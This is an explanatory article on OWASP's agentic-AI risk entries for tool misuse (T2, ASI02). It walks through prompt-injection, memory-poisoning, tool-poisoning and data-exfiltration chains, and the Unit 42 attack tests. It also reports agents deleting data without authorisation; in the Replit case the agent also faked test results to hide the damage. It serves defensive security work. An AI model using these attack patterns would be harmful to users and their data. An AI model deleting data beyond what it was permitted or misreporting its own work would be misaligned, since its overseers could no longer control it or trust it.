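# OWASP's guidance on tool misuse and exploitation by AI agents (ASI02 and T2)

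## What OWASP means by tool misuse

Tool misuse is a security risk in which an AI agent does harm with a tool it has permission to use. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses steps and takes actions toward a goal. A tool is any function, command or outside service that the agent can call to read data or to act, such as a database query, a payment service or a mail account. The harm can happen without a break-in. For example, an agent with ordinary access to customer records and email can end up mailing the records to a stranger.

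OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit known for its lists of the most serious software security risks. Its GenAI Security Project began with such a list for applications built on large language models, and in December 2024 it launched a separate Agentic Security Initiative for agents. At the launch, OWASP (2024) argued that agents which call outside services or run code on their own create new vulnerabilities where they interact with external systems. Contributors come from security vendors, large technology firms and public bodies. The expert review group named on OWASP's *Agentic AI Security Initiative* page includes people from Microsoft, Cisco, the Alan Turing Institute and the US standards institute NIST. The initiative has defined tool misuse twice, as threat T2 in one document and as risk ASI02 in another, and the definitions differ on whether it requires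 an attacker.

### How an agent calls a tool

A language model only produces text, so other software has to turn that text into action. Suppose a company connects its agent to a mail account. The developer writes a short entry for the tool, with a name such as `send_email`, a plain-English description, and the arguments it takes (recipient, subject, body). The software shows the model the user's request and the entries for all the available tools. The model picks the tool whose description fits and writes out its name with a value for each argument. The software then runs the call, usually with the agent's own credentials, and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then either picks another tool or answers the user. A request to send Dana the June invoice might take three calls, one to find the file, one to look up the address, and one to send the email.

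*LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, lists four common ways to connect agents to tools: direct connections to a service's programming interface, the LangChain framework, OpenAI's function calling, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an Anthropic standard that lets agents find and call tools offered by separate servers. In all four, the model generates the choice of tool and the arguments as text. The mail server receives a valid request from a valid account and cannot check whether the request serves the user.

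The model receives everything as one stream of text: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions, and whatever the agent has just fetched from a web page or an inbox. Developers mark the source of each part and train models to respect the marks, but this learned behavior can fail, and the model may follow an instruction it finds in an email. Security researchers call attacks that exploit this weakness "prompt injection". In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the hostile text to the model, while in indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides it in content that the agent will read later. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, explains that the model may then treat the hidden text as part of its prompt.

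In a known example from June 2025, researchers demonstrated that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, records this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

According to *SoK*, an attack on a tool can work only if the agent has the tool and the model controls its parameters, and attackers often get that far through prompt injection. Almost any useful agent meets those two conditions. A loosely worded request from an honest user can also steer the model, because it enters the same stream of text and the model has to guess what it means before filling in the arguments.

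### A threat model and a ranked list

T2 comes from OWASP's *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations*, first published in February 2025. The document is a threat model, a structured account of what could go wrong in a system and what to do about it, written for people who build and defend agents. OWASP describes a typical agent's components and then poses six questions about the agent. The third is whether it acts through tools, commands or outside integrations, and a yes leads to T2. The original edition had fifteen threats, according to Briefly's *OWASP Flags Tool Misuse as Critical Threat for Agentic AI*. Version 1.1, from December 2025, has seventeen, numbered T1 to T17.

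ASI02 is the second entry in OWASP's "Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026", dated December 9, 2025. OWASP (2025) presents the list as a clear starting point for organizations that want to reduce the most critical risks. More than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed to it. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the launch post by project leaders Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, describes version 1.1 of the threat model as a "minor update" to align it with the new list.

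OWASP made only light edits for version 1.1, which left inconsistencies. It still explains why it has added no separate threat for the supply chain, but a few pages later it lists one, T17. The T2 entry also remains narrower in scope than ASI02.

Neither document seems to have changed since. In late August 2026, OWASP's initiative page listed newer companion guides, including one on building secure MCP servers, but no new edition of the Top 10 or the threat model. Kumar and colleagues, who closed their catalog on September 5, 2026, still used the December 2025 list.

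### T2: an attacker deceives the agent

OWASP describes T2 twice in version 1.1, briefly in a table of threats and at more length in the section that explains them. Both descriptions begin with attackers who "manipulate AI agents". The attacker can be the person typing to the agent or someone who plants text where the agent will find it. OWASP calls the second case Agent Hijacking and counts it as part of T2.

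The attacker deceives the agent, using "deceptive prompts or commands" according to the table and "deceptive prompts and operational misdirection" according to the longer text. A thief who steals the agent's access token and calls the mail server directly does not deceive the agent, and OWASP puts that under a different threat, T9.

The agent misuses tools that it was deliberately given, and it stays "within granted permissions." In OWASP's longer wording, the harm is unauthorized data access, system manipulation or resource exploitation.

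Access can be unauthorized and still fall within an agent's granted permissions, because "authorized" can refer to technical permission or to an approved use. The database accepts the agent's credentials, but nobody approved what the agent does with the access. For example, a company gives its agent the customer records so that it can answer customers, but the database doesn't record that purpose. OWASP adds that agents can chain tools into long sequences of "seemingly legitimate actions", which makes the attack hard to detect. Each call passes its own check, and the harm comes from the calls' combined effect or from whom they serve.

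### ASI02: four causes, one of them an attack

Some accounts of ASI02 distort its defining sentence. Sunglasses' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, a security vendor's page mapping its product to the list, quotes the sentence from OWASP's PDF. It gives four reasons why an agent might "misuse legitimate tools": prompt injection, misalignment, unsafe delegation and an "ambiguous instruction". The results are data exfiltration (sending data to someone who should not have it), manipulated tool output, or a hijacked workflow. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02*, a guide from another vendor, gives the same four causes.

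Other summaries give different causes. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* lists ambiguous prompts, over-privilege and poisoned inputs. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists unsafe delegation and "parameter injection". A slide in *Agentic Security* by Sotiropoulos (2026), who co-leads the OWASP list, gives "prompt manipulation or privilege control", but the slide is marked "Release Candidate", so its wording may come from a draft. The direct quotation is the safest guide, because none of these three summaries mentions misalignment, and unsafe delegation and ambiguous instructions each appear in only one of them.

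Of the four, only prompt injection requires an attacker. The sentence does not define the other three, so the definitions here follow common usage. Misalignment means the agent pursues a goal, or uses a method, that the people responsible for it did not want. Delegation is unsafe when a person or another agent hands over a task with more authority than the task needs, or with too little context to do it safely. An ambiguous instruction can be read in a harmful way, and the agent may read it that way.

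Like T2, ASI02 involves a legitimate tool and an agent with valid permissions. Kumar and colleagues' working rule, which does not mention an attacker, is that a case counts as ASI02 when the agent "uses a legitimate tool unsafely while remaining within its granted privileges".

The wider scope doesn't quite fit OWASP's own text. The causes include honest mistakes, but the listed results still look like the results of attacks. Exfiltration and hijacking suggest that someone is receiving the data or taking control, while the sentence omits plain destruction of data, the most obvious thing for a confused agent to do. Sotiropoulos does name destructive actions when explaining the entry, but in both the explanation and the worked example, attackers influence the agent's choice of tool or its arguments.

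### An agent deletes the wrong data

According to Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI02*, a developer asked Google's AI coding assistant to clear a project's cache in December 2025, and the agent deleted the entire D: drive, including years of photos, documents and code. The agent had misread a routine request and had the permissions to act on its mistake, without any attacker being involved.

The botched cache cleanup is not T2, because it involved no attacker and no deception, even though the tool was legitimate and the permissions and harm were real. The nearest entry in the threat model is T7, Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors, which in the table covers harm "without direct malicious input" and mentions agents that misinterpret goals. T7 fits badly, though, because OWASP says there that such behavior emerges from advanced reasoning "rather than just random error or prompt failure", and the cleanup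 may be that sort of error. The longer description of T7 also includes attackers as one of the causes. A team could therefore work through the whole threat model and find no natural place to record the risk that an agent deletes the wrong folder.

Under ASI02 the case is easy: an ambiguous instruction, or at least a misunderstood one, and a legitimate tool.

Sotiropoulos's example shows why the wider definition is attractive. A tool accepts commands in ordinary language, such as an instruction to clean up old items, and an attacker's crafted input gets the agent to treat valid records as old. The agent deletes the records and then emails the affected data out. Without an attacker, the agent would have no one to email the data to, but it could still misinterpret "old" and delete valid records, and their owner would still lose them.

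Failures without an attacker are also a large part of the public record. Kumar and colleagues found no adversary in 92 of their 487 records, and 87 of those 92 involved real harm. Some of these involve robots and vehicles, so the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action are more relevant here. Of these, 81 involved real harm, including 34 with no adversary and 44 that were attacks in the wild. These figures reflect what people chose to publish and do not show how often agents fail. The researchers also work for a company that sells agent security products, a conflict of interest they disclose. Even with these limits, accidents make up too much of the recorded harm to be treated as a minor problem.

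A team's definition of tool misuse affects what it tests. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 test cases in the InjecAgent benchmark depend on an instruction planted by an attacker. An agent could pass them all and still wipe a drive when someone asks it to clear a cache. OWASP uses a broader definition. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) likewise counts both attacks on agents and accidental harm to users from misaligned actions as matters of agent security.

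The drawback is that one label now covers events that call for different responses. After an attack, somebody has to find the planted text, work out who else received it and assume that the attacker will try again. After an accident, the investigation is about the wording of the request, the model's judgment and why the agent could delete so much. Screening incoming content for hidden instructions might have stopped the attack in Sotiropoulos's example, but it would not have protected the D: drive, where the only instruction came from the owner. A limit on what the agent can delete would help in both cases. The title "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" could have made the distinction, with misuse for accidents and exploitation for attacks, but the defining sentence uses "misuse" for all four causes. As a result, readers can't tell from the label "ASI02" alone whether an incident was deliberate.

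When there is no attacker, it is also harder to say what the agent was authorized to do. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, after repeated instructions to change nothing. If the agent was authorized to do whatever its credentials allowed, it used a legitimate tool unsafely within its granted privileges, which is ASI02. If it was authorized to do only what the user had told it to do, it left its authorized scope, which points to ASI10, Rogue Agents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues chose ASI10, and the agent's misleading reports afterwards also support that choice. Version 1.1 of the threat model, from December 2025, lists the Replit case under supply chain attacks.

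## How legitimate tools are turned to harmful ends

OWASP's T2 entry lists six attack scenarios, and the same document adds an example of tool misuse for each of three systems, an office copilot, a home security system and an expenses workflow. OWASP describes each scenario and example in a sentence or two, mostly without explaining how the misuse works.

Galileo lists seven attack patterns for ASI02, in its own words rather than OWASP's. The list can be partly checked against the entry's first draft, which M and Goodman put up for review on GitHub in *Update ASI02_Tool_Misuse_and_Exploitation .md*. Five of the seven patterns have a counterpart among the draft's eight examples. The exceptions are altered tool descriptions and chains of calls that slip past security software. OWASP's final text may differ from both.

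### Bad arguments

In one T2 scenario, an attacker gets a booking agent to reserve 500 seats instead of one, which causes a financial loss. The booking tool might take a flight, a passenger's name and a number of seats, all filled in by the model. The airline's system can check that 500 is a whole number and that the agent is allowed to make bookings. It may well accept the order, since groups book in bulk.

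OWASP doesn't explain how the attacker changes the number. The scenario's title, "Parameter Pollution Exploitation", uses a term from web security that usually means sending the same parameter twice so that different parts of the software read different values. That would be an ordinary software bug, but OWASP also writes that the attacker tricks the system, which suggests something closer to deception.

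An example from Galileo shows how a false claim could deceive an agent without any hidden instruction. A customer's administrator tells the agent that the company has just renewed its contract, and asks for the top subscription plan and 500 more seats. The agent checks that the account exists but not what the contract covers, and gives the customer a plan it never bought.

The same error can happen without anyone intending it. A reviewer of M and Goodman's draft suggested adding an example of an agent that picks up a wrong figure from a web page or a company document, calls the right function, and enters the wrong income in an accounting spreadsheet.

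The damage a bad argument can do depends on what the tool accepts. Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks*, a vendor's guide to the list, describes an email summarizer that can also send and delete mail, and a customer-records tool that can reach every record. Fidelis Security, another vendor, illustrates ASI02 with a bot that should look up order histories but can also issue refunds. In each case the developer has connected a broader tool than the job needs, so the model can cause harm just by picking the wrong function or record.

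### Harmful sequences

In another T2 scenario, an attacker chains a customer service agent's tools to extract high-value customer records and send them out through an automated email system. Galileo's ASI02 list includes the same pattern, an internal query followed by a transfer to an outside address. M and Goodman's draft breaks it into three calls: a database read, an export to a spreadsheet file, and an email to an outside domain. Suppose the agent works for an online shop and the attacker has hidden an instruction in a support ticket.

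1. The agent searches the customer database for the people who spend the most. The database checks the agent's credentials, which allow it to read customer records because it needs them to answer customers. Staff might run the same search to plan a loyalty offer.
2. The agent exports the results to a file. The export tool handles only data that the agent has already read, and the company produces similar reports every week.
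3. The agent emails the file to the attacker. The mail server checks that the account may send mail. It can't reject an address for being outside the company, because nearly all the customers have outside addresses.

An alert on any one of these three calls would fire constantly during legitimate use. Together they amount to theft, because the last call emails a file found by the search in the first to someone who has no right to it. Neither the database nor the mail server has a record of both the search and the email. Only the software that runs the agent handles all three calls, and it may treat each one as a separate request.

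Participants in the draft review agreed to drop this example because they saw it as a problem of identity and privilege. If Galileo's list is accurate, the final entry still includes the pattern. Sotiropoulos also treats the pattern as central to ASI02, describing harmful sequences of legitimate tools that remain "in policy".

The pattern can also defeat endpoint detection and response (EDR) programs, which many companies use to watch their computers for signs of an attack. Galileo lists an attack in which an agent gets past EDR by chaining calls that are each harmless on their own. A program that looks for suspicious single actions would not flag any of them.

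An agent can leak data through any tool that can send text to an outsider, not only email. In OWASP's copilot example, hidden instructions make the agent search the user's personal data for something sensitive and send it to the attacker in a calendar invitation. The calendar service delivers the invitation's title and description to every guest, so the data would still leak if the company had blocked the copilot from sending email.

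The expenses example starts with a malformed invoice that is still valid enough for the agent to process. The agent exports customer records and emails them to the attacker's domain, and it makes no further checks because the email tool is a trusted part of the workflow.

The home security example may need only one tool call. An attacker tricks the agent into clearing the intrusion logs so that a break-in goes undetected. This destroys evidence, but the same command can be used for routine maintenance.

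A sequence can also involve more than one agent. In another of M and Goodman's examples, one agent convinces a second to perform a privileged task. The second agent's tools then receive a normal request from an agent that is allowed to make it.

### Scale

Some actions do serious harm only because the agent repeats them. In a T2 scenario, an attacker tricks a document-processing system into generating malicious documents and sending them out in a large phishing attack (fraudulent messages that get people to open a file or give up a password). The agent uses its tools for their normal purpose. A firm automates its mailings so that nobody has to look at each document, and the recipients may trust mail from a firm they know.

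Repeated calls can also run up a bill. M and Goodman use the term "loop amplification" for a planning agent that calls an expensive service again and again, until the service fails or the money runs out. An agent might do this if it retried after every error message. At five cents a call and two calls a second, it would spend $2,880 in eight hours.

OWASP's threat model also covers this kind of cost, but under T4, Resource Overload. There, the attacker causes the repetition by repeatedly sending an agent requests that trigger calls to an outside service. The agent uses up its quota, legitimate users can't get through, and the owner pays for the calls.

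Galileo's example of a loop is an ordering agent at the fast-food chain Taco Bell, which ordered 18,000 glasses of water in one session without any attack. The example is doubtful, because Galileo also writes that the agent "did what it was told", and a single order for 18,000 glasses would be a bad argument to one tool call, like the 500 seats, not a loop. The difference matters because a cap on the number of calls would stop a loop but let one enormous order through.

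### Corrupted inputs

The last three T2 scenarios are about how the attacker reaches the model. The most direct is prompt injection, in which the attacker changes the agent's goal and the agent runs a malicious command through a shell tool, which passes typed commands to the operating system. The tool's one argument can be almost any command, including one that deletes every file, so permission to use it allows many actions the developer never had in mind. M and Goodman's draft has a similar example, in which an agent passes the model's output to a shell without checking it.

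Indirect injection can cause what Galileo calls a "tool pivot", in which a poisoned document redirects the agent from its task to a harmful use of a legitimate tool. The draft gives another example, a research agent that follows malicious links, downloads malware or obeys instructions hidden in a page.

A second route is the agent's memory. Some agents keep notes between sessions, such as a customer's preferences or the outcome of an earlier task. In the T2 scenario, an attacker plants false information in this memory, and the agent acts on it in later sessions, bypassing security checks. In an example from OWASP's separate entry on memory poisoning, an attacker keeps repeating a false pricing rule to an AI travel agent until its memory lists chartered flights as free. The agent then makes bookings without payment, using a booking tool that is working correctly.

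The attacker can also poison a vector database, which agents use to search large collections of documents. The database stores passages of text as lists of numbers so that software can find the passages closest in meaning to a question. In the T2 scenario, the attacker adds misleading content to the database, and the agent retrieves it and makes an unsafe or unauthorized decision as a result.

These routes differ in how far the damage spreads. An injected email, on its own, affects the session in which the agent reads it. A false memory stays until someone removes it. A poisoned passage in a shared database can reach every user whose question matches it, even if they have had no contact with the attacker.

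Galileo describes a hospital agent that summarizes treatment guidelines for physicians. Someone who can edit the hospital's internal wiki hides an instruction in a protocol, and the agent doubles the recommended opioid doses in its summary. A busy physician relies on the summary without opening the original. The agent used only document retrieval and summarization, which few people would consider dangerous tools.

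### Misleading tools

An attacker who controls a tool's name and description can influence which tool the model chooses without changing the tool's code. According to Galileo, ASI02 includes attacks that alter a tool's description or its schema (the specification of its arguments). The agent's calls to the tool then have unintended arguments or side effects.

OWASP's threat model also includes a version of this, titled "Tool Misuse via Descriptive Exploitation". An attacker puts a misleading or overly broad description in a shared tool registry. Another agent relies on that description and calls the tool, leaking data or triggering a privileged operation. OWASP lists the scenario under T16, which covers abuse of the protocols that connect agents and tools, rather than under T2.

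False tool descriptions can also affect legitimate tools, because text in one tool's entry can change how the model uses another. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this general type of attack, known as tool poisoning, against WhatsApp. Zealynx, a security vendor, counts the WhatsApp attack as a case of ASI02.

An attacker registers a malicious tool under a name close to that of a trusted one, and the agent calls the wrong tool. M and Goodman's draft calls this "tool squatting" and also applies the term to tricking the automated systems that agents use to discover tools.

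Lookalike tools fit awkwardly under tool misuse because they were never legitimate, and the draft's introduction places malicious and impersonated tools under the supply chain entry, ASI04. The agent still makes the same kind of mistake as in the other scenarios by trusting text that it should have checked.

### Tests and real incidents

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested several of these mechanisms soon after OWASP first published its threat model. The researchers built an assistant for investors from three agents. One talks to the user and assigns tasks to the other two. The second finds financial news with a search engine and a web reader. The third manages the user's portfolio with a database, a source of stock prices and a Python code interpreter. The researchers built the assistant with two open-source frameworks, once with CrewAI and once with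 AutoGen, using the same instructions, models and tools. The users and their transactions were synthetic.

Unit 42 then ran nine attacks on both versions. Three only gathered information about which agents there were, what instructions they had, and what inputs and outputs their tools used. The other six targeted data and credentials, and Unit 42 labels them as tool misuse, among other threats.

In the simplest of the six, the attacker only has to ask the assistant to read a "news" website whose address belongs to a private server inside the company's network. The first agent passes the job to the news agent as usual. The web reader can reach any address on the network, so it fetches the private page. Like the 500 seats, the address is a bad argument.

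Two attacks used the code interpreter. In one, the interpreter read credential files that a developer might leave by mistake in a folder shared with it. In the other, it obtained an access token from the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives programs on a cloud machine information about that machine and its accounts.

Two more attacks used the database. One extracted the contents of a table through SQL injection, an old technique in which the attacker slips database commands into an ordinary input. The other changed a reference in a request to point to a different user's data. In the last attack, a malicious web page made the assistant leak the user's conversation history.

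Unit 42 concluded that most of the weaknesses came from insecure design, misconfiguration and unsafe connections to tools, and had little to do with the framework. The researchers tested a system they had built themselves, so the results show that the attacks are possible but not how often they would succeed against an agent in use at a company. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection for AI applications and advertises it in the report.

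Some of the attacks depended on flaws that software had long before agents. If the database tool had checked who owned each record, it would not have returned another user's data, whatever the model requested. Unit 42 also found that an attacker doesn't always need prompt injection, because loosely written instructions can leave an agent open to harmful requests made in plain terms.

Sotiropoulos points out that in EchoLeak, the June 2025 demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant leaked data using the victim's own permissions. In a variant Sotiropoulos also describes, the attacker's message sits in an email thread, and when the user asks for a summary of the thread, the agent sends earlier emails and their attachments outside the company. According to Fidelis Security, the EchoLeak flaw now has a patch.

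In a real attack on Amazon's Q coding agent, someone inserted a prompt into its code on GitHub instructing it to wipe the user's system to a "near-factory state". Amazon unknowingly published the change in version 1.84.0, which OWASP says affected thousands of developers. The prompt failed to run as intended. OWASP classifies the case as a supply chain attack because the malicious prompt arrived in an official update, but the attack also relied on the agent's ordinary ability to run commands and delete files.

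In a more recent case, from April 2026, an agent at the software company PocketOS deleted production data, the live data a service runs on. Speakeasy's *The OWASP Agentic Top 10, explained*, a vendor's guide, reports the loss as real and mentions no attacker.

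## How tool misuse differs from Excessive Agency and related risks

OWASP's term "Excessive Agency" is older than its work on tool misuse. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in OWASP's 2025 list for language model applications, defines it as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions when a model's output is "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated", regardless of what caused the model to malfunction. For example, a bot that can issue refunds when its job is only to look up orders has this vulnerability even before anyone exploits it.

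OWASP traces Excessive Agency to three root causes, and an application can have more than one. Excessive functionality means that a tool can do more than the job needs. For example, a developer who wants an agent to read documents might pick a third-party tool that can also modify and delete them. Excessive permissions means that the account a tool uses has more rights than the tool needs. A tool meant only for reading a database might log in with an account that can also add, change and delete records. Even if the model has no delete function to call, an attacker could use the account's extra rights through SQL injection. Excessive autonomy means that the application takes high-impact actions without a check, such as deleting a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

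### Why OWASP treats them separately

In its threat model, OWASP describes T2 as only "partially covered" by Excessive Agency. It argues that older applications used tools only within one session, whereas agents have memory, act with more autonomy, and can delegate work to other agents and chain tools into long sequences.

The three main reasons for separating tool misuse from Excessive Agency are memory, chaining and delegation, but they are weaker than they seem. Only memory is new. The 2025 entry on Excessive Agency already describes chaining, in which agents call a model repeatedly and feed each output into the next call, and it covers delegation by listing a compromised fellow agent as a possible trigger. All three also make harm more likely or harder to trace, which is a difference of degree.

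A clearer distinction is between what people have given an agent (Excessive Agency) and what the agent does with it (tool misuse). Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems ...*, likewise describes Excessive Agency in terms of the tools, credentials and scopes a model can reach. MITRE's public catalog of software weaknesses lists Excessive Agency as another name for operating with more privilege than necessary. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) puts privilege risks and behavior risks under separate headings.

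A reviewer can find Excessive Agency before the agent runs by comparing its tools and permissions with its job. Tool misuse happens while the agent is running, so the evidence is in the calls it makes.

Some vendors distinguish the two risks differently. Snyk's training lesson *Agentic tool misuse and exploitation* treats Excessive Agency as a question of whether an agent should act on its own, and tool misuse as a question of how it uses its tools once it can. Galileo likewise associates Excessive Agency with "model-level autonomy". Both descriptions leave out excessive functionality and excessive permissions.

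### Three email agents

Suppose a developer builds an agent to summarize incoming mail and gives it a mail tool that can also send messages. The agent has Excessive Agency even if it never sends anything.

Suppose a support agent answers customers by email. It has to send mail to outside addresses, but it can read only the record of the customer it is helping. A customer forwards it a stranger's message containing a hidden instruction to copy the reply to the stranger's address. The agent obeys, and the stranger receives the customer's order history. This is tool misuse, even though the agent had only the tools and access its job required.

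Snyk's example, a help-desk agent called HelpDeskAI, has both faults. It can fetch any customer's record, not just the one a ticket concerns. A ticket arrives containing text copied from an internal email, including an instruction to retrieve "all related customer records" and send confirmation outside the company. The agent treats this as guidance, retrieves a full profile with billing history and internal notes, and drafts an email containing sensitive account details. An employee skims the draft and approves it because the agent has usually been accurate. The agent then handles similar tickets the same way for an hour, until a customer reports receiving someone else's information.

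Limiting HelpDeskAI to the record of the customer on the ticket would have stopped data from leaking between customers, but the agent could still have sent a customer the company's internal notes about them.

In OWASP's example of Excessive Agency, a malicious email gets the mailbox summarizer to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward what it finds. OWASP suggests preventing this with a tool that can only read mail, a login that permits only reading, or a user who reviews each draft and presses "send". The first two would stop the support agent from doing its job, which is to send mail.

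### Are they just cause and effect?

One objection to the distinction is that tool misuse is just a consequence of Excessive Agency. *Living off the agent*, a page by the security vendor Aviatrix, calls Excessive Agency "the common root cause". Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's guidance for app developers, includes the attack in its definition, describing a model whose overly broad permissions let someone trick it into harmful actions. On this view, a company that gave every agent only the minimum agency it needed would have little tool misuse.

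The objection is right about many cases, including the attack on the mailbox summarizer. It fails for the support agent, which an attacker could misuse even though it had no unnecessary tools or access. One could reply that the support agent had too much autonomy, since nobody approved its emails. But if every harmful action counts as proof of too much autonomy, "excessive" no longer means "more than the job needs". Approval is also unreliable, as HelpDeskAI's reviewer showed.

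Coarse permissions are part of the difficulty. A mail account can allow or forbid sending, but it normally has no setting that limits a message to what the customer ought to know. Snyk makes a similar point about HelpDeskAI's customer-records tool. Its developers intended narrow lookups for one customer at a time, but they defined the tool only as a way to fetch customer data. A better-designed tool would block some misuse, but a useful support agent still has to decide which facts go into each reply.

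Adversa AI tries to fit both ideas into one scheme by making over-privilege one of five categories of tool misuse, alongside misalignment, tool poisoning, unsafe chaining and wrong parameters. It puts every incident in exactly one category, but the HelpDeskAI incident fits two, because HelpDeskAI had an over-privileged customer-records tool and chained it unsafely with email.

Even when the damage is clear, it can be hard to tell whether an agent had too much agency. Snyk reports that Amazon's coding tool Kiro erased the environment it was working in and caused a 13-hour disruption. To classify that case, an investigator would need to know whether Kiro's task required permission to delete the environment.

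### Least agency

OWASP's agentic list includes a principle called least agency, which TechRepublic summarizes as giving agents the minimum autonomy they need for "safe, bounded tasks". It extends least privilege, the older rule that a user or program should have only the access its task requires.

In an example from PolicyLayer's *What is Least Agency?*, a vendor's explainer, an agent has access to a payment tool but needs a person's approval for each payment, or can pay only amounts below a threshold. Least privilege determines whether the agent gets the tool at all, and least agency determines which payments it can decide on alone.

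Others use "least agency" somewhat differently. ThreatLocker, another vendor, describes it as avoiding unnecessary autonomy, especially where agentic behavior adds no value. That raises the question of whether to use an agent at all, since an ordinary script can send the same report every Monday. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security chiefs, recommends the narrowest capability that still completes the task, which is close to least privilege.

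The idea isn't entirely new, because OWASP's 2025 entry on Excessive Agency already recommended human approval for high-impact actions. But it helps with cases that least privilege can't handle. The support agent could answer routine questions alone and hold any email with an unexpected second recipient for a person to check. That rule might have caught the leak to the stranger, but it wouldn't catch a reply that told the right customer too much.

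### Goal hijack

Tool misuse also overlaps with other entries in OWASP's agentic list, such as goal hijack (ASI01). Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 risks in agentic AI* describes goal hijack as redirecting an agent's goals or plans through injected instructions or poisoned content. Tool misuse instead concerns how the agent uses its tools.

Tool misuse and goal hijack can each happen without the other. The coding assistant that wiped a drive was still trying to clear a cache, so it misused a tool without anyone hijacking its goal. In one of OWASP's scenarios for T6, the threat model's version of goal hijack, an attacker traps an agent in endless self-analysis, and the agent stops working without needing to call any tool.

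Most attacks involve both goal manipulation (T6) and tool misuse (T2), because an attacker usually changes an agent's goal to get it to do something. OWASP mentions Agent Hijacking under both threats. In another T6 scenario, an attacker tells a chatbot to ignore its instructions and chain tools to steal data or send unauthorized emails, which would fit just as well under T2. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use EchoLeak, the demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot, as their example of ASI01, although the assistant also leaked data through access it legitimately had. Their example of ASI02 is the attack on Amazon's Q coding agent, an attack the threat model lists under supply chain.

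### Privilege abuse and the confused deputy

Privilege abuse (ASI03) involves access that someone should not have had. In a scenario for the corresponding threat, T3, an attacker persuades an agent to take on temporary administrator rights for troubleshooting, then exploits a misconfiguration to keep them. AI Engineering Explorer's reference page *Tool Misuse* distinguishes the two risks on this basis, since an agent that only misuses a tool gains no new rights.

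The hardest cases involve a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who has less. The Agentic AI Wiki's *Data Exfiltration & Tool Misuse* gives the classic example of a compiler that has permission to write to a system directory. A user without that permission tricks the compiler into writing there for them. In OWASP's version, an agent can query a database but doesn't check who is asking, so an attacker can get it to run queries they could not run directly.

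That example could fall under ASI02, because the agent never exceeds its own permissions, or ASI03, because the attacker gets access they were never supposed to have. One way to decide is to ask whether the system would have let the user do the same thing directly. If not, the main fault is in how the company handles privileges, and running each query with the user's own permissions would fix it. That fix would not have stopped EchoLeak, where the assistant was already using the victim's permissions, so tool misuse describes that case better.

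A confused deputy can also be a case of Excessive Agency. One of OWASP's examples of excessive permissions is a tool that should read one user's documents but logs in with an account that can open everyone's. This overlap helps explain why vendors disagree about which risk replaced Excessive Agency. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* calls privilege abuse the "agentic evolution" of Excessive Agency, while Galileo describes ASI02 as building on it. OWASP's threat model supports both views, since it describes both T2 and T3 as partially covered by Excessive Agency.

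### Unexpected code execution

Microsoft describes ASI05 as turning code that an agent writes or runs into "unintended execution, compromise, or escape". According to AI Engineering Explorer, an attack is ASI05 rather than tool misuse if the attacker exploits a code execution vulnerability. Suppose an attacker hides a system command in a file name, and an agent's image-resizing tool runs it. This is unexpected code execution because the tool was never meant to run commands.

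That test is less helpful for the T2 scenario in which prompt injection leads an agent to run a malicious command through a shell tool. A shell tool is meant to run commands, so the attacker doesn't need a flaw in it. The scenario is therefore tool misuse by AI Engineering Explorer's test, but it also fits Microsoft's description of ASI05. OWASP's description of T11, its code execution threat, also includes manipulating agents into running unauthorized commands. If the agent didn't need a shell for its job, the scenario also involves Excessive Agency.

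OWASP also splits the risks of email agents across several categories. It uses the attack on the mailbox summarizer as its example of Excessive Agency and lists the theft of customer records by email under T2. It puts an agent tricked into sending malicious mail in a user's name under T9 (identity spoofing), and one that leaks mail after ambiguous commands under T11.

### The Replit deletion

OWASP's decision to list the Replit case under supply chain attacks is harder to defend. In its account, the coding agent hallucinated a fake database, deleted the real one and produced false test results to hide the failure. OWASP blames poor separation between the test and production environments, tools that ran without isolation, and prompts that the system executed without validation.

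OWASP defines a supply chain attack as one in which adversaries compromise a component, such as a plugin or an update, before it reaches the agent. Its account of the Replit case mentions no adversary and no compromised component. Poor separation meant that an agent doing test work could reach live data, which suggests Excessive Agency. ASI02 and ASI10 (Rogue Agents) would also fit better than supply chain. An incident report would be more useful if it recorded separately what the agent could do, what it did and what triggered it, since a single code captures only part of that.

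### The 2026 list and its changed codes

OWASP has since revised the list that contains Excessive Agency, moving that risk from sixth place to third. The new edition, which OWASP (2026) dates to August 3, also maps its risks to the agentic Top 10.

According to Constantin, this was the first edition to use recorded incidents in the ranking, with a weight of one quarter against three quarters for practitioners' consensus. Constantin reports 6,639 incidents, while Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vendor's summary, reports 7,714. The larger figure may include incidents that OWASP analyzed but didn't use in the ranking.

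Practitioners' votes sometimes differed from the incident data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection stayed first despite relatively few recorded incidents. Because practitioners' views carried three quarters of the weight, the rise of Excessive Agency may reflect growing concern as much as growing harm. Its third place can't be compared with ASI02's second place because the two lists rank different sets of risks.

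The new order also changed the codes. Excessive Agency is now LLM03, and LLM06 refers to a different risk. The T2 entry cites both codes from the 2025 list, where LLM06 means Excessive Agency and LLM03 means Supply Chain. References to these codes therefore need the year to avoid confusion.

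## The recommended controls and how well they work

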